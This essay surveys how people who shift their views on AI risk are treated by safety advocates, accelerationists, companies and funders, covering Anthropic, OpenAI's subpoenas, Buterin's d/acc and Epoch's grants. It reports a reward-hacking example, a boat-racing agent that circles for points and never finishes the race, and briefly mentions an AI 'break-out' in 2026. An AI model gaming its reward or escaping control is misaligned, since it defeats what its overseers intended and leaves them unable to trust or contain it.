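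Andrew Day, a senior editor at *The American Conservative*, a magazine of the American right, wrote in *The Left Is Right About AI* after the Hugging Face attack that he had become very worried about AI. He called this an "embarrassing confession" because it meant agreeing with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein at a time when, he thought, the right was coming to regard "AI doomerism" as foolish or worse. Before explaining why Klein was right, Day spent several sentences attacking him on other subjects. A reader of Loury would recognise this as a way of proving that he still belonged. His position put him at odds with the magazine's executive director, but the magazine published the article, another senior editor was an ally, and he described the staff as a big tent on AI.

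Dean Ball is a useful comparison because he has not changed his mind about AI risk. He wrote most of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, describes himself as a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist. In his piece *2023*, he argues that intelligence alone cannot tell an AI everything it needs to know. Even a very clever person with a map of a dry planet would have to wait to see exactly where its rivers would run after 50 years of rain. He thinks taking over the world involves many such problems. He adds that he would also support a ban if he believed an AI could develop advanced nanotechnology practically overnight, which is a rare case of a techno-optimist saying what would change his mind.

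But he rejects the "anti-doom" crowd, who he thinks dismiss almost any risk that sounds exotic. Persuasion's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* recounts that in 2026 he also publicly opposed the administration he had worked for, after the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He called this a tough decision and mentioned the stresses of the previous month, but thanked his readers for their kindness. His *Biography* lists positions at the Foundation for American Innovation and the Heritage Foundation, and says he advises METR. He has evidently kept friends in several camps, but opposing a government action is different from announcing that AI may kill everyone.

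Investors have spoken up too. Ian Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI companies, argued in the *Financial Times* in April 2023 that the race to "God-like AI" should slow down. Two months later the British government chose him to chair its new AI taskforce, with £100 million to spend. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic when David Sacks accused it of fear-mongering (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Both men were already rich and well connected, so we can infer little about Marta's experience from theirs.

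If Marta left to found a company, she might need only one investor to say yes, whereas Ines loses something whenever one of her nine ties fails. Suppose five firms might fund Marta's company, and each has a 30% chance of refusing because of her views. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If they all follow the same leading investor, the chance is 30%. The number of techno-optimist investors therefore matters less than whether they copy one another, and the public record doesn't show how often they would.

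### A thinner record

These accounts offer less evidence than those from the safety community. Smith, Constantin and Day describe changes in their opinions and some awkwardness, but none of them reports losing a job, a home or a friend. Nothing in their accounts is comparable to Elmore's description of her break or the long forum threads about Mechanize. A detailed account by a former e/acc member of what they lost by leaving would be valuable.

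The simplest explanation is that becoming more worried does less social harm, because techno-optimist circles are looser than the safety community. Someone who leaves those circles also joins a majority of the public. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded its question differently, but a worried engineer would probably find sympathy from family.

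There may also be little evidence because the costs are hidden. The safety community argues in public, under real names, on forums that keep everything. Start-up investors turn people down in private and don't have to give a reason. An anonymous e/acc account can stop posting. A founder who becomes worried may say nothing until she has sold the company, because she has employees and shareholders to consider. Smith and Constantin write for readers of their own newsletters, which makes them easier to find and harder to punish than an engineer whose shares have not vested. The people who have said the most about the subject are therefore probably among those who risked the least.

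### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI's treatment of some of its critics in 2025 is better documented, because the company used the courts. Encode, a non-profit with three staff, had criticised OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional business and had helped draft SB 53, a California law on the safety of the most advanced AI. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner, and served him with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*.

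OpenAI, which was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit at the time, wanted to know who funded Encode and whether the group had dealt with Musk or with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Calvin said these questions were easy because no such documents existed, and wrote on X that Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to its staff. He was more troubled by a request for all communications about SB 53, including its possible effect on OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, received similar demands in Oklahoma. He wrote that if OpenAI had merely asked whether Musk was paying him, he would have answered "man I wish". Fortune reports that he thought OpenAI was effectively demanding a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about its restructuring.

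Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI had reason to ask who was behind it. He described the subpoenas as a routine part of litigation.

Kwon's explanation covers the questions about Musk reasonably well. A group that enters a lawsuit can expect questions from the other side's lawyers, and sending a deputy is an ordinary way to deliver legal papers, however alarming it feels. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Encode's communications about a state law to answer Musk. Even if the company only wanted evidence, a tiny group must find lawyers to handle the request. Calvin said that free legal help had saved Encode thousands of dollars, perhaps tens of thousands, according to *These nonprofits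 lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

The subpoenas let a worried insider see what might await her if she joined the critics, but they don't show how accelerationists treat a former ally, because Calvin and Johnston had not changed their minds. Calvin continued to campaign for SB 53, but said he had kept quiet about the matter until California's governor signed the bill, so as not to distract from it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that safety groups saw the subpoenas and Sacks's remarks as attempts to intimidate them.

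Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on keeping to its mission, wrote on X that the subpoenas did not seem great and that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He still worked there the following year.

### When leaders say it first

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that Anthropic's attempt at "a middle way" now required more prudence. He wanted companies to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Anthropic would first give outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Companies would then coordinate with each other, and agreements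 between countries would follow.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the proposal, though Nadella did not want a handful of companies to control the oversight. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects these replies along with hostile ones. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending their motives were purely altruistic, since nothing prevented them from slowing down on their own. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called them a cartel.

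The critics had evidence of mixed motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, granted that Amodei's concern was genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown might benefit the company in the lead. Musk's company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic. But Altman said that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and that doing so would be "ill-advised" while people were so concerned about safety. That could be a real sacrifice, or an excuse for a delay that suited the company anyway.

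A leader who speaks first can make it easier for everyone who shares his view to speak, but the size of the effect depends on how many people are almost ready to. In the earlier example of 100 people, ten already spoke and 20 stayed silent, each waiting for a certain number of others to speak. If the 20 need 11, 12, 13 and so on up to 30 speakers, one leader who joins the ten starts a chain that brings in all of them. If they need 11, 13, 15 and so on up to 49, he brings in only one. Even if they count his voice as five voices, only five of the 20 will speak.

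The endorsements of September 2026 resemble such a chain, except that the people in it had not been silent. Musk had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Altman said that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and the company had already interrupted some of its training. Hassabis had recently proposed a standards body. The leaders did not really go first, either. Jacob Coxon, a four-month employee of Anthropic, had resigned earlier that week, taking a greater risk than the chief executives who followed him. Alberto predicted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei would get a good hearing because others had prepared the way.

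The leaders probably changed which words a techno-optimist could use. Ten days after the essay, Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Readers who accept this can support a slower pace and still call themselves accelerationists, so they don't have to admit that the decels were right. Amodei similarly argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause, which lets people who opposed a pause then support pacing now without admitting a mistake. This language doesn't protect people who support Krueger's call for a moratorium, because "pacing" implies that development continues.

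Marta could now repeat Amodei's view at work without seeming eccentric. But some listeners would suspect her of helping the largest companies shut out smaller ones, and investors in start-ups are especially likely to make that accusation.

The leaders' support didn't protect anyone who depended on the White House. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials reconsidering that attitude after a powerful new model appeared. But when reporters asked Donald Trump about a slowdown in September 2026, he answered that "whoever wins AI, wins". He said the country could put up guardrails but that "negative forces" were raising the subject, and he has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". An official who agreed with Amodei after that would have been contradicting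 the president.

Some people came under pressure to sound more afraid. In *Some of All Fears*, the technology commentator Andrew Sharp described how a listener had berated him for not speaking up for ordinary people who were terrified of AI. Six days after Amodei's essay, he wrote that their anxiety was rational but that the debate of the previous ten days had been absurd and irresponsible.

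## Why are middle positions attacked from both sides?

Ines once put her p(doom) at 40% and Marta once put hers at 1%, but both now put it at 5%. If they met, they might agree about most things. Ines thinks a pause would do more harm than good, which is easy to reconcile with Marta's view that outsiders should test powerful models before release. But Ines's housemates may think she has joined the accelerationists, while Marta's colleagues may call her a doomer.

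A simple model can produce this pattern. In it, opinions run from 0, for stopping AI development now, to 10, for building as fast as possible. The safety community's firmest members are at 1, the accelerationists are at 9, and each camp attacks anyone more than 3 points away. Someone at 5 is 4 points from both camps, so both attack her. Someone at 3 is 2 points from the safety camp and 6 from the accelerationists, so only the accelerationists attack her.

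| Position | Distance from the camp at 1 | Distance from the camp at 9 | Camps attacking, if each tolerates 3 points | Camps attacking, if each tolerates 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If each camp tolerates *t* points, both will attack anyone whose position *x* satisfies

1 + *t* < *x* < 9 − *t*.

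If two camps sit at 1 and 9 on a scale of views about AI risk, and each attacks anyone farther away than its tolerance, then at a tolerance of 3 both camps attack everyone between 4 and 6. At a tolerance of 4, nobody is attacked by both, and at 5, only the people between 4 and 6 are attacked by neither. A fairly small change in tolerance can therefore turn the middle from the most attacked position into the least attacked.

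The camps can also make life harder for moderates by becoming more extreme. If they move from 1 and 9 to 0 and 10 and still tolerate views up to 3 points from their own, the range that both attack doubles in width, from between 4 and 6 to between 3 and 7, even though no moderate has changed her mind. A moderate can avoid one camp's attacks by slightly misstating her view. For example, with the camps at 1 and 9, someone at 5 could publicly claim to be at 4. She will probably lean towards whichever camp her friends are in.

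### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published *My techno-optimism* (2023) about a month after Andreessen's manifesto. In one heading he warns of "very high costs" to delaying technology, and in the next he writes of AI that "it is worth being uniquely careful". He calls his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He argues that people should speed up technologies that help them protect themselves, such as air filters, rapid vaccines and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority.

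Buterin (2025) explains *d/acc* by removing one part at a time. Without the emphasis on defence, it becomes a decentralised e/acc, in which attackers keep the advantage until there is a catastrophe or a strongman offers protection. Without decentralisation, people must trust a central authority that may cause the disaster. If people try to slow technology down, they lose its benefits, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

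Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind Based Beff Jezos, made the accelerationist case against d/acc in a debate with Buterin in March 2026. According to the crypto exchange MEXC's second-hand summary of the long conversation, Verdon argued that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than any rule or technical constraint can concentrate it. Buterin had already answered the general point in his essay, arguing that spreading AI widely does nothing to stop humans as a whole from losing power to AIs.

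Buterin found an objection from the safety community more compelling. The objection was that if AI will match humans in three years and far exceed them in another three, there is no time to build up defences, so governments must also slow down the dangerous work. He conceded that his first essay had offered little on this and proposed two measures. He would make people legally liable for the harm their AI causes, starting with its users, and perhaps also hold owners liable when an AI hacks their computers, to encourage them to secure their machines.

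If that proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover every chip in the world, so nobody could quietly exempt their own army. Buterin considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. He admits that both measures only buy time, since in five years a laptop may be able to do what a supercomputer does now.

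Another objection, in *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, is that large groups can build anything small groups can, and more. For example, people can put solar panels on their roofs, but only a large organisation can make them. Buterin's own survey of the field partly supports this, since he acknowledges that the leading projects in vaccines, brain interfaces and most other d/acc technologies are proprietary. A worried reader could add that defences usually improve after an attack, which doesn't help if the first attack kills everyone.

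Buterin nevertheless had a fairly easy time. He reported that the responses were largely positive. 80,000 Hours interviewed him and advertised a start-up programme for people his ideas had inspired. The programme offered 12 weeks of living costs in return for an option to invest $250,000. He debated Verdon on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from Andreessen's firm whose host has argued publicly against an AI pause. Both camps seem to have allowed him closer to 5 points than 3. He had never belonged to either camp, so neither could accuse him of leaving, and he gave each something to quote. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen admired how Buterin brought together ideas "often thought to be in tension".

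### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an assumption that they say utopian and dystopian visions of AI share. Both, they write, tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They argue that AI is instead comparable to electricity and the internet, which transformed society and were still "normal".

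They separate invention, innovation and diffusion, which happen at different speeds. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates the stages with language models (an invention), an AI code editor (a product) and individuals who use it to make simple apps (early adoption). He sees a big gap between models and products, and says that testing a model doesn't tell us whether the products built on it are useful. On this view, an improvement in a laboratory can be sudden, but it takes much longer to change the rest of the world. Stephens, in a post of the same name, quotes the essay's outline, which calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". The two writers want governments to focus on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

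People worried about AI attacked the essay at length. Scott Alexander, a well-known rationalist blogger, wrote a rebuttal, "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". In 2026, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology* argued that the essay had significant flaws and called it terrifying to acknowledge how different AI might be. When a reader of the LessWrong copy complained that she was repeating Alexander, she agreed that there was a lot of overlap but thought it useful to make the points again with another year of evidence. OpenAI's break-out in July 2026 has since given such critics a better example than they had in 2025, although it is little evidence of how quickly hospitals and offices will adopt AI.

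Accelerationist attacks on the essay are harder to find, although accelerationists have reasons to dislike it. If AI diffuses slowly, it will not deliver the sudden abundance they promise, and people regulate normal technologies. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay for Jotwell pointed out that its argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, and expected people to misread the word "normal". But an accelerationist who only wants an argument against extinction fears can quote the title and ignore the rest, so accelerationists may have found the essay more useful to cite than to attack.

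"AI as Normal Technology" states that even transformative technologies count as normal, which answers people who read the word as "unimportant". A companion guide published in September 2025 explains the essay's meaning further. Critics in the safety community are unlikely to accept this reply, because they understand the claim well enough and think it is false.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect AGI (AI as capable as people across the board) to sweep away existing institutions, and they cite Andreessen's phrase "our Philosopher's Stone" as an example. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had earlier published Narayanan and Kapoor's paper, published this work in May 2026.

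### Anthropic between Sacks and the pause advocates

Anthropic was founded by people who feared what AI might do. It builds some of the most powerful models in the world and warns that such models could be catastrophic. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, described this combination in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he gave in Berkeley and published in October 2025. He said he was optimistic about how fast AI will improve and about people's ability to control it, but also "deeply afraid". He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light hoping to find a pile of clothes on a chair and finds a real creature.

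Clark's best evidence was a 2016 video that he and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published of an AI agent trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. The agent learned to collect points by circling back to the same barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire along the way, and never finished the race. Clark thinks today's language models have the same problem, because developers train them on an imperfect measure of helpfulness. He wanted the public to force companies like his to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems.

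The day after Clark published the speech, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to make national law through California, Nolan reports, and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's criticism.

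Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei replied at more length a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He preferred a national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

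This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small rivals with paperwork. It is weaker on the state laws, since Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on them. But 99 senators also opposed the ban, and a single company can hardly be responsible for their votes. Zeff, who was in the audience for Clark's speech, thought it sounded genuine and said that a sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve antagonizing the federal government.

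Amodei's statement also listed Anthropic's $200 million agreement with the Department of War, its praise for Trump's AI plan and its growth from $1 billion to $7 billion in annualised revenue within nine months. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described much of this as obvious for the head of an American AI company. In December Amodei went to Washington to repair relations. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that one point of agreement was the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race.

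A pause advocate such as Holly Elmore would see that list as an admission of guilt. In June 2026 the journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that the wider public reacts similarly when the leaders of AI companies describe the risks openly and then say, in effect, that they are going to build the technology anyway. Anthropic still argues that careful developers should be at the front. But pause advocates take its leaders' assurances to Sacks that they want to win the race as more evidence of complicity, while Sacks takes the fear they express to worried people as more evidence of fear-mongering.

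Both accusations start from the same mismatch between what the company says and what it does. Sacks takes its actions as evidence that its words are a sales technique, while pause advocates believe its words and conclude that its actions are indefensible. These conclusions are incompatible, and both may be wrong.

### The open-weights letter

In 2026 Anthropic drew criticism for holding a middle position on a narrower question, open-weights models, which anyone can download, run and modify. On 24 July a coalition of 25 companies published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which Anthropic did not sign. According to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, critics spent several days accusing the company of quietly lobbying Washington to restrict such models and so weaken its Chinese competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic "has never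 advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Someone at the other end of the scale could complain that Anthropic wants too few restrictions. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so a company that fears catastrophe might be expected to want a ban. But the accusations Amodei replied to came from people who thought Anthropic wanted too many restrictions. On this question the company was probably closer to 3 than to 5, near enough to the safety community that only one camp attacked it. Its commercial interests make its position harder to interpret, since it sells access to closed models and free ones compete with them.

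### What the scale leaves out

Anthropic looks moderate on a single scale, but it holds something close to each camp's strongest view on a different question. Suppose one scale rates views of AI's danger from 0 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (harmless), and another rates views on building it from 0 (build nothing) to 10 (build at full speed). The safety camp is at 1 on both and the accelerationists are at 9 on both. If Anthropic is at 2 on danger and 8 on building, its average is 5. But it is 1 point from the safety camp on danger and 7 on building, and for the accelerationists those distances are reversed. Each camp sees a near-ally doing something outrageous, which may be more annoying than a stranger who is 4 points away on both scales.

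People who expect AI to bring catastrophe and people who expect it to bring abundance both think it will soon change the world greatly. On a 10-point scale of how much change they expect, both camps would be near 9 and Narayanan and Kapoor at perhaps 3. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore not in the middle either, and a compromise over the speed of development would not bring them closer to either camp.

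Financial interests affect how critics interpret a position. Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" but said that his firm had invested in it. Sacks was a venture capitalist before he advised the White House. The argument between Hoffman and Sacks soon stopped being about AI. Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Hoffman answered that Sacks had not read his post.

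The model also leaves out where people started. It places Ines and Marta at the same point and gives them the same critics, although Ines's critics are her friends and Marta's critics control her shares. Epoch AI, whose director has mixed views, drew much of its harshest criticism from people who had thought of its staff as allies. An outsider such as Buterin can hold similar opinions without disappointing anyone.

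### Attacks as evidence

Critics in the model respond to how far a position is from their own, which has nothing to do with how far it is from the truth. Being attacked from both sides is therefore no sign that a position is about right, though people in that situation often take it as one. Yudkowsky's p(doom) is above 95% and Andreessen's is zero, so someone at 5% and someone at 50% can each truthfully say that Yudkowsky thinks them complacent and Andreessen thinks them hysterical, even though they can't both be right.

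A better argument for the middle is that each camp has noticed something real and exaggerated it. If so, the truth probably lies between them, but this has to be shown with evidence, and the midpoint is a poor guide to the truth. If the accelerationists moved from 9 to 7 on a scale of opinion while the other camp stayed at 1, the midpoint would fall from 5 to 4 even if no one had learned anything about AI.

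The content of an attack can still be useful. Buterin asked which objection was strongest and added a proposal in response, which he would have had no reason to do if he had only counted his critics on each side.

The opposite charge is that people choose the middle because it is comfortable. oliviahelens thinks *AI as Normal Technology* stays popular mainly because people, herself included, would like it to be true. She may be right about the readers, but a comforting belief can also be correct. Its popularity also doesn't show that the paper's authors were looking for comfort, since they had to defend 15,000 words against people who had thought about little else for years.

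In the model, the charge that middle positions are comfortable is plausible only if the camps are tolerant. If each camp tolerates a difference of 3 points, the middle is the least comfortable place on the scale. But someone can have enemies in both camps and still be comfortable, because most people belong to neither. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book, and Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly while the company has both built AI and warned about it. Clark says he came to his beliefs reluctantly, after a decade of watching AI improve whenever developers used more computing power. He is sincere as far as anyone can tell, but people are usually sincere about conclusions that also suit them.

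Asking what would change a moderate's mind can help show why they hold their position. Buterin, for example, has named the stronger measure he would support if liability rules proved insufficient. A moderate who can't name anything similar may simply hold a middle position to avoid arguing with people they know.

### What the camps have to fear

Members of both camps may have good reasons to tolerate so little disagreement. If people in the safety camp think only very strict policies would prevent a catastrophe, then to them a moderate policy fails just as badly as a lax one, and it is more likely to become law because it sounds reasonable. This makes the moderate the more dangerous opponent to them. A reader who accepts that AI is a normal technology will not support emergency measures, and a talented graduate who might have refused to work for a reckless company may be happy to join a careful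 one.

Accelerationists have similar worries about moderates who love technology. Clark is harder to dismiss than someone who dislikes computers, because he spent years as a technology journalist and helped to found one of the industry's most successful companies. He told his audience that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and asked for transparency rules to be ready before one came. Anyone who thinks delay leads to deaths would find that alarming. Buterin's weekly permits might alarm them more, because governments that had built such a system for emergencies could then use it for other purposes.

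Moderates also weaken the insults that unite each camp. Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become a very effective insult in Washington, and that it discourages impressionable young people from working on safety by making caution look unambitious. The insult works less well when a successful founder says he is afraid. "Sellout" is also harder to use against someone like Buterin, who has never worked for an AI laboratory and wants a way to switch off most of the world's AI chips.

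Doubters also find it easier to leave a camp when another camp holds similar views. Ines might never join the accelerationists, but she could quickly become a follower of Buterin and keep most of her opinions. A camp that attacks Buterin's followers as fiercely as it attacks accelerationists makes that move harder, which may persuade some doubters to stay. Others may expect their friends to treat them as accelerationists either way, and join the accelerationists for the higher salary.

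## How do funders and employers treat people who change their minds?

Disapproval can make a moderate's life unpleasant, but her funder or employer decides whether she can go on working in the field. Either may have a good reason to drop someone whose views have changed. A group that campaigns for a treaty to halt AI can hardly keep a director who has come to oppose one. Dropping the director is a judgement of fit, because it depends on whether the person can still do the work the money is for. If she can, and loses the money anyway, that looks much more like punishment. One way to check is to compare her treatment with how the same organisation would have treated someone in the same position who held the ordinary opinion.

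### Epoch AI's grants after Mechanize

If Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had meant to make an example of an organisation, its chance came in April 2025, when three people from Epoch founded Mechanize and Epoch's director said that he too wanted faster AI. Epoch AI's *Funders*, a page that lists donations of $70,000 or more, gives these figures for its largest donor:

| Date on Epoch's page | Grant | Purpose |
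|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | General support |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improving a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
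| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The five grants before April 2025 total $13.3 million, and the three from 2026 total $26.1 million. The forum member who put the funder's support at $9 million during the Mechanize quarrel seems to have counted grants only up to April 2023. The $8.5 million grant may have come before or after the announcement, since Epoch gives only the month.

Even the months are approximate. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025), a grant record from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, dates the $4.1 million grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch does. But even if Epoch's other dates were off by ten months either way, all the 2026 grants would still come after Mechanize.

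So the funder did not cut Epoch off, and it has since roughly doubled the total it had given before that April. Epoch also received $195,000 and $451,000 in 2026 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported Holly Elmore's campaign for a pause. Both donors must have had a good idea of what they were funding, since Epoch says on the same page that its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world, that it takes no side, and that many of its projects may help to advance the technology.

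Epoch's funder evidently still thought the sceptics were useful enough to justify the risk, discussed earlier, that they would leave to speed up AI. It may think a company like Mechanize does little harm, or it may value Epoch's data very highly.

Individual researchers may not fare as well as Epoch, which produces figures that people on every side of the debate use. If a researcher now thinks that deception by AI systems is rare, a grant-maker may fairly ask why he should pay her to look for it, and she may have trouble answering.

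### How much a refusal proves

Open Philanthropy's staff have told forum readers that they turn down the vast majority of the opportunities they see, that a refusal doesn't reveal its reason, and that most of the guesses they hear about their reasons are wrong. They add that a grant doesn't mean they endorse everything the recipient thinks. These claims are convenient for a funder because nobody can check them. But the point about refusals is mostly right, because when a funder turns down most opportunities, a single refusal is weak evidence of any particular reason.

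Suppose a fair funder accepts 10% of proposals from critics and a prejudiced one accepts 2%. A critic who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and is then refused, should raise her probability that the funder is prejudiced only from 50% to 52%, because a fair funder would refuse her 90% of the time and a prejudiced one 98%. Ten independent refusals to ten critics would raise it only to 70%. A single grant to a critic would lower it from 50% to 17%.

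A critic's own rejection is therefore weak evidence, even when the critic has guessed correctly. The Epoch grants are stronger evidence, though Epoch is a neutral organisation with some sceptical staff. A proposal to show that the funder's AI programme is misguided would be a harder test.

### Cremer and Kemp

The best-known complaint about funding and dissent came from Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They objected to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which takes the fullest development of technology to be plainly good and leaves little room for other ideas of a good future. They did not claim that catastrophes were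 unlikely.

In a forum post that accompanied the paper in December 2021, Cremer wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over whether to publish it. The disagreements were partly about money. Senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing the movement's central figures could make it impossible to get funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some readers of the drafts accused them of bad intentions or poor scholarship. Cremer also thanked many others for debating the paper's arguments on their merits and improving it.

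The scholars in that account only said what they feared a funder would do, and Cremer named no grant that anyone had refused or withdrawn. When someone called Nick publicly addressed funding, Cremer, posting on the forum as CarlaZoeC, thanked him and called it "helpful for anyone who might worry about funding". She wrote that effective altruists had so far been kind to her since publication, and that she hoped her example would encourage others.

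Other members doubted Cremer's story because they suspected that the hostility had been toward an early collaborator, Émile Torres, a philosopher who had become one of the movement's harshest opponents. She replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres because of disagreements over tone and content, and that the people who discouraged them had seen a completely different paper. She admitted that the split was also tactical, since many effective altruists discounted anything with Torres's name on it. About 30 people commented on the drafts, and Cremer and Kemp worked hard to soften the tone, but outsiders then found the paper too timid.

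In a Vox essay, *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Cremer (2023) later described disagreeing with the movement's assumptions as "rather exhausting". After FTX collapsed, she wrote on the forum that she was sick of hearing that she argued in bad faith. She had sent William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, a list of institutional reforms, but after a meeting and one more email she never heard from his team again. It would be hard to call this punishment, since reformers are often ignored. When Griffes (2023), in *[Link] How effective altruists ignored risk* brought the Vox essay to the forum, a member called JWS found some of its concerns very legitimate, disliked "a few potshots", and hoped she would not give up on the community.

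Kemp also told MIT Technology Review (*Inside effective altruism*, 2022) that he thought a small number of funders with a particular ideology "either consciously or unconsciously select" the ideas they like, so researchers must speak the funders' language to advance. A funder can end up with a field that agrees with it without punishing any critics, because it is more easily convinced by proposals from people who share its views.

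Anonymous critics made a stronger claim about fear in early 2023. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?* says that many effective altruists probably agree with much of its criticism but stay silent because speaking would endanger their careers and their chance of "ever getting funded again". A sceptical researcher asked the critics who, apart from Cremer and Kemp, had suffered serious personal consequences for criticism. They answered that one shouldn't expect many examples, because frightened people don't publish. That is true, but it means their theory fits a lack of known victims as well as it fits a long list of them. In the Cremer and Kemp episode, the documented pressure came from colleagues who feared a funder. Whether the funder would have done what they feared is unknown.

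### The end of support for rationality projects

In June 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that the foundation Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of smaller causes, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and would not by default enter new ones in the near term. One of the causes it dropped was building up the rationalist community. Open Philanthropy apologised to grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

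Moskovitz explained in the comments that such grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation as well as costing him money, and that he did not want to answer for projects he only half believed in. He suggested that if the rationalists wanted to act freely, they should find donors who shared more of their ideology, especially their habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea apart from who else holds it and what it might be used for.

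Oliver Habryka of Lightcone replied that he wanted the funder to evaluate him on his effect on AI risk, a priority they shared, rather than give him complete freedom. He thought it extreme to exclude a whole community instead of letting Open Philanthropy's staff judge each case. At the end of that year, Lightcone asked LessWrong's readers for about $3 million.

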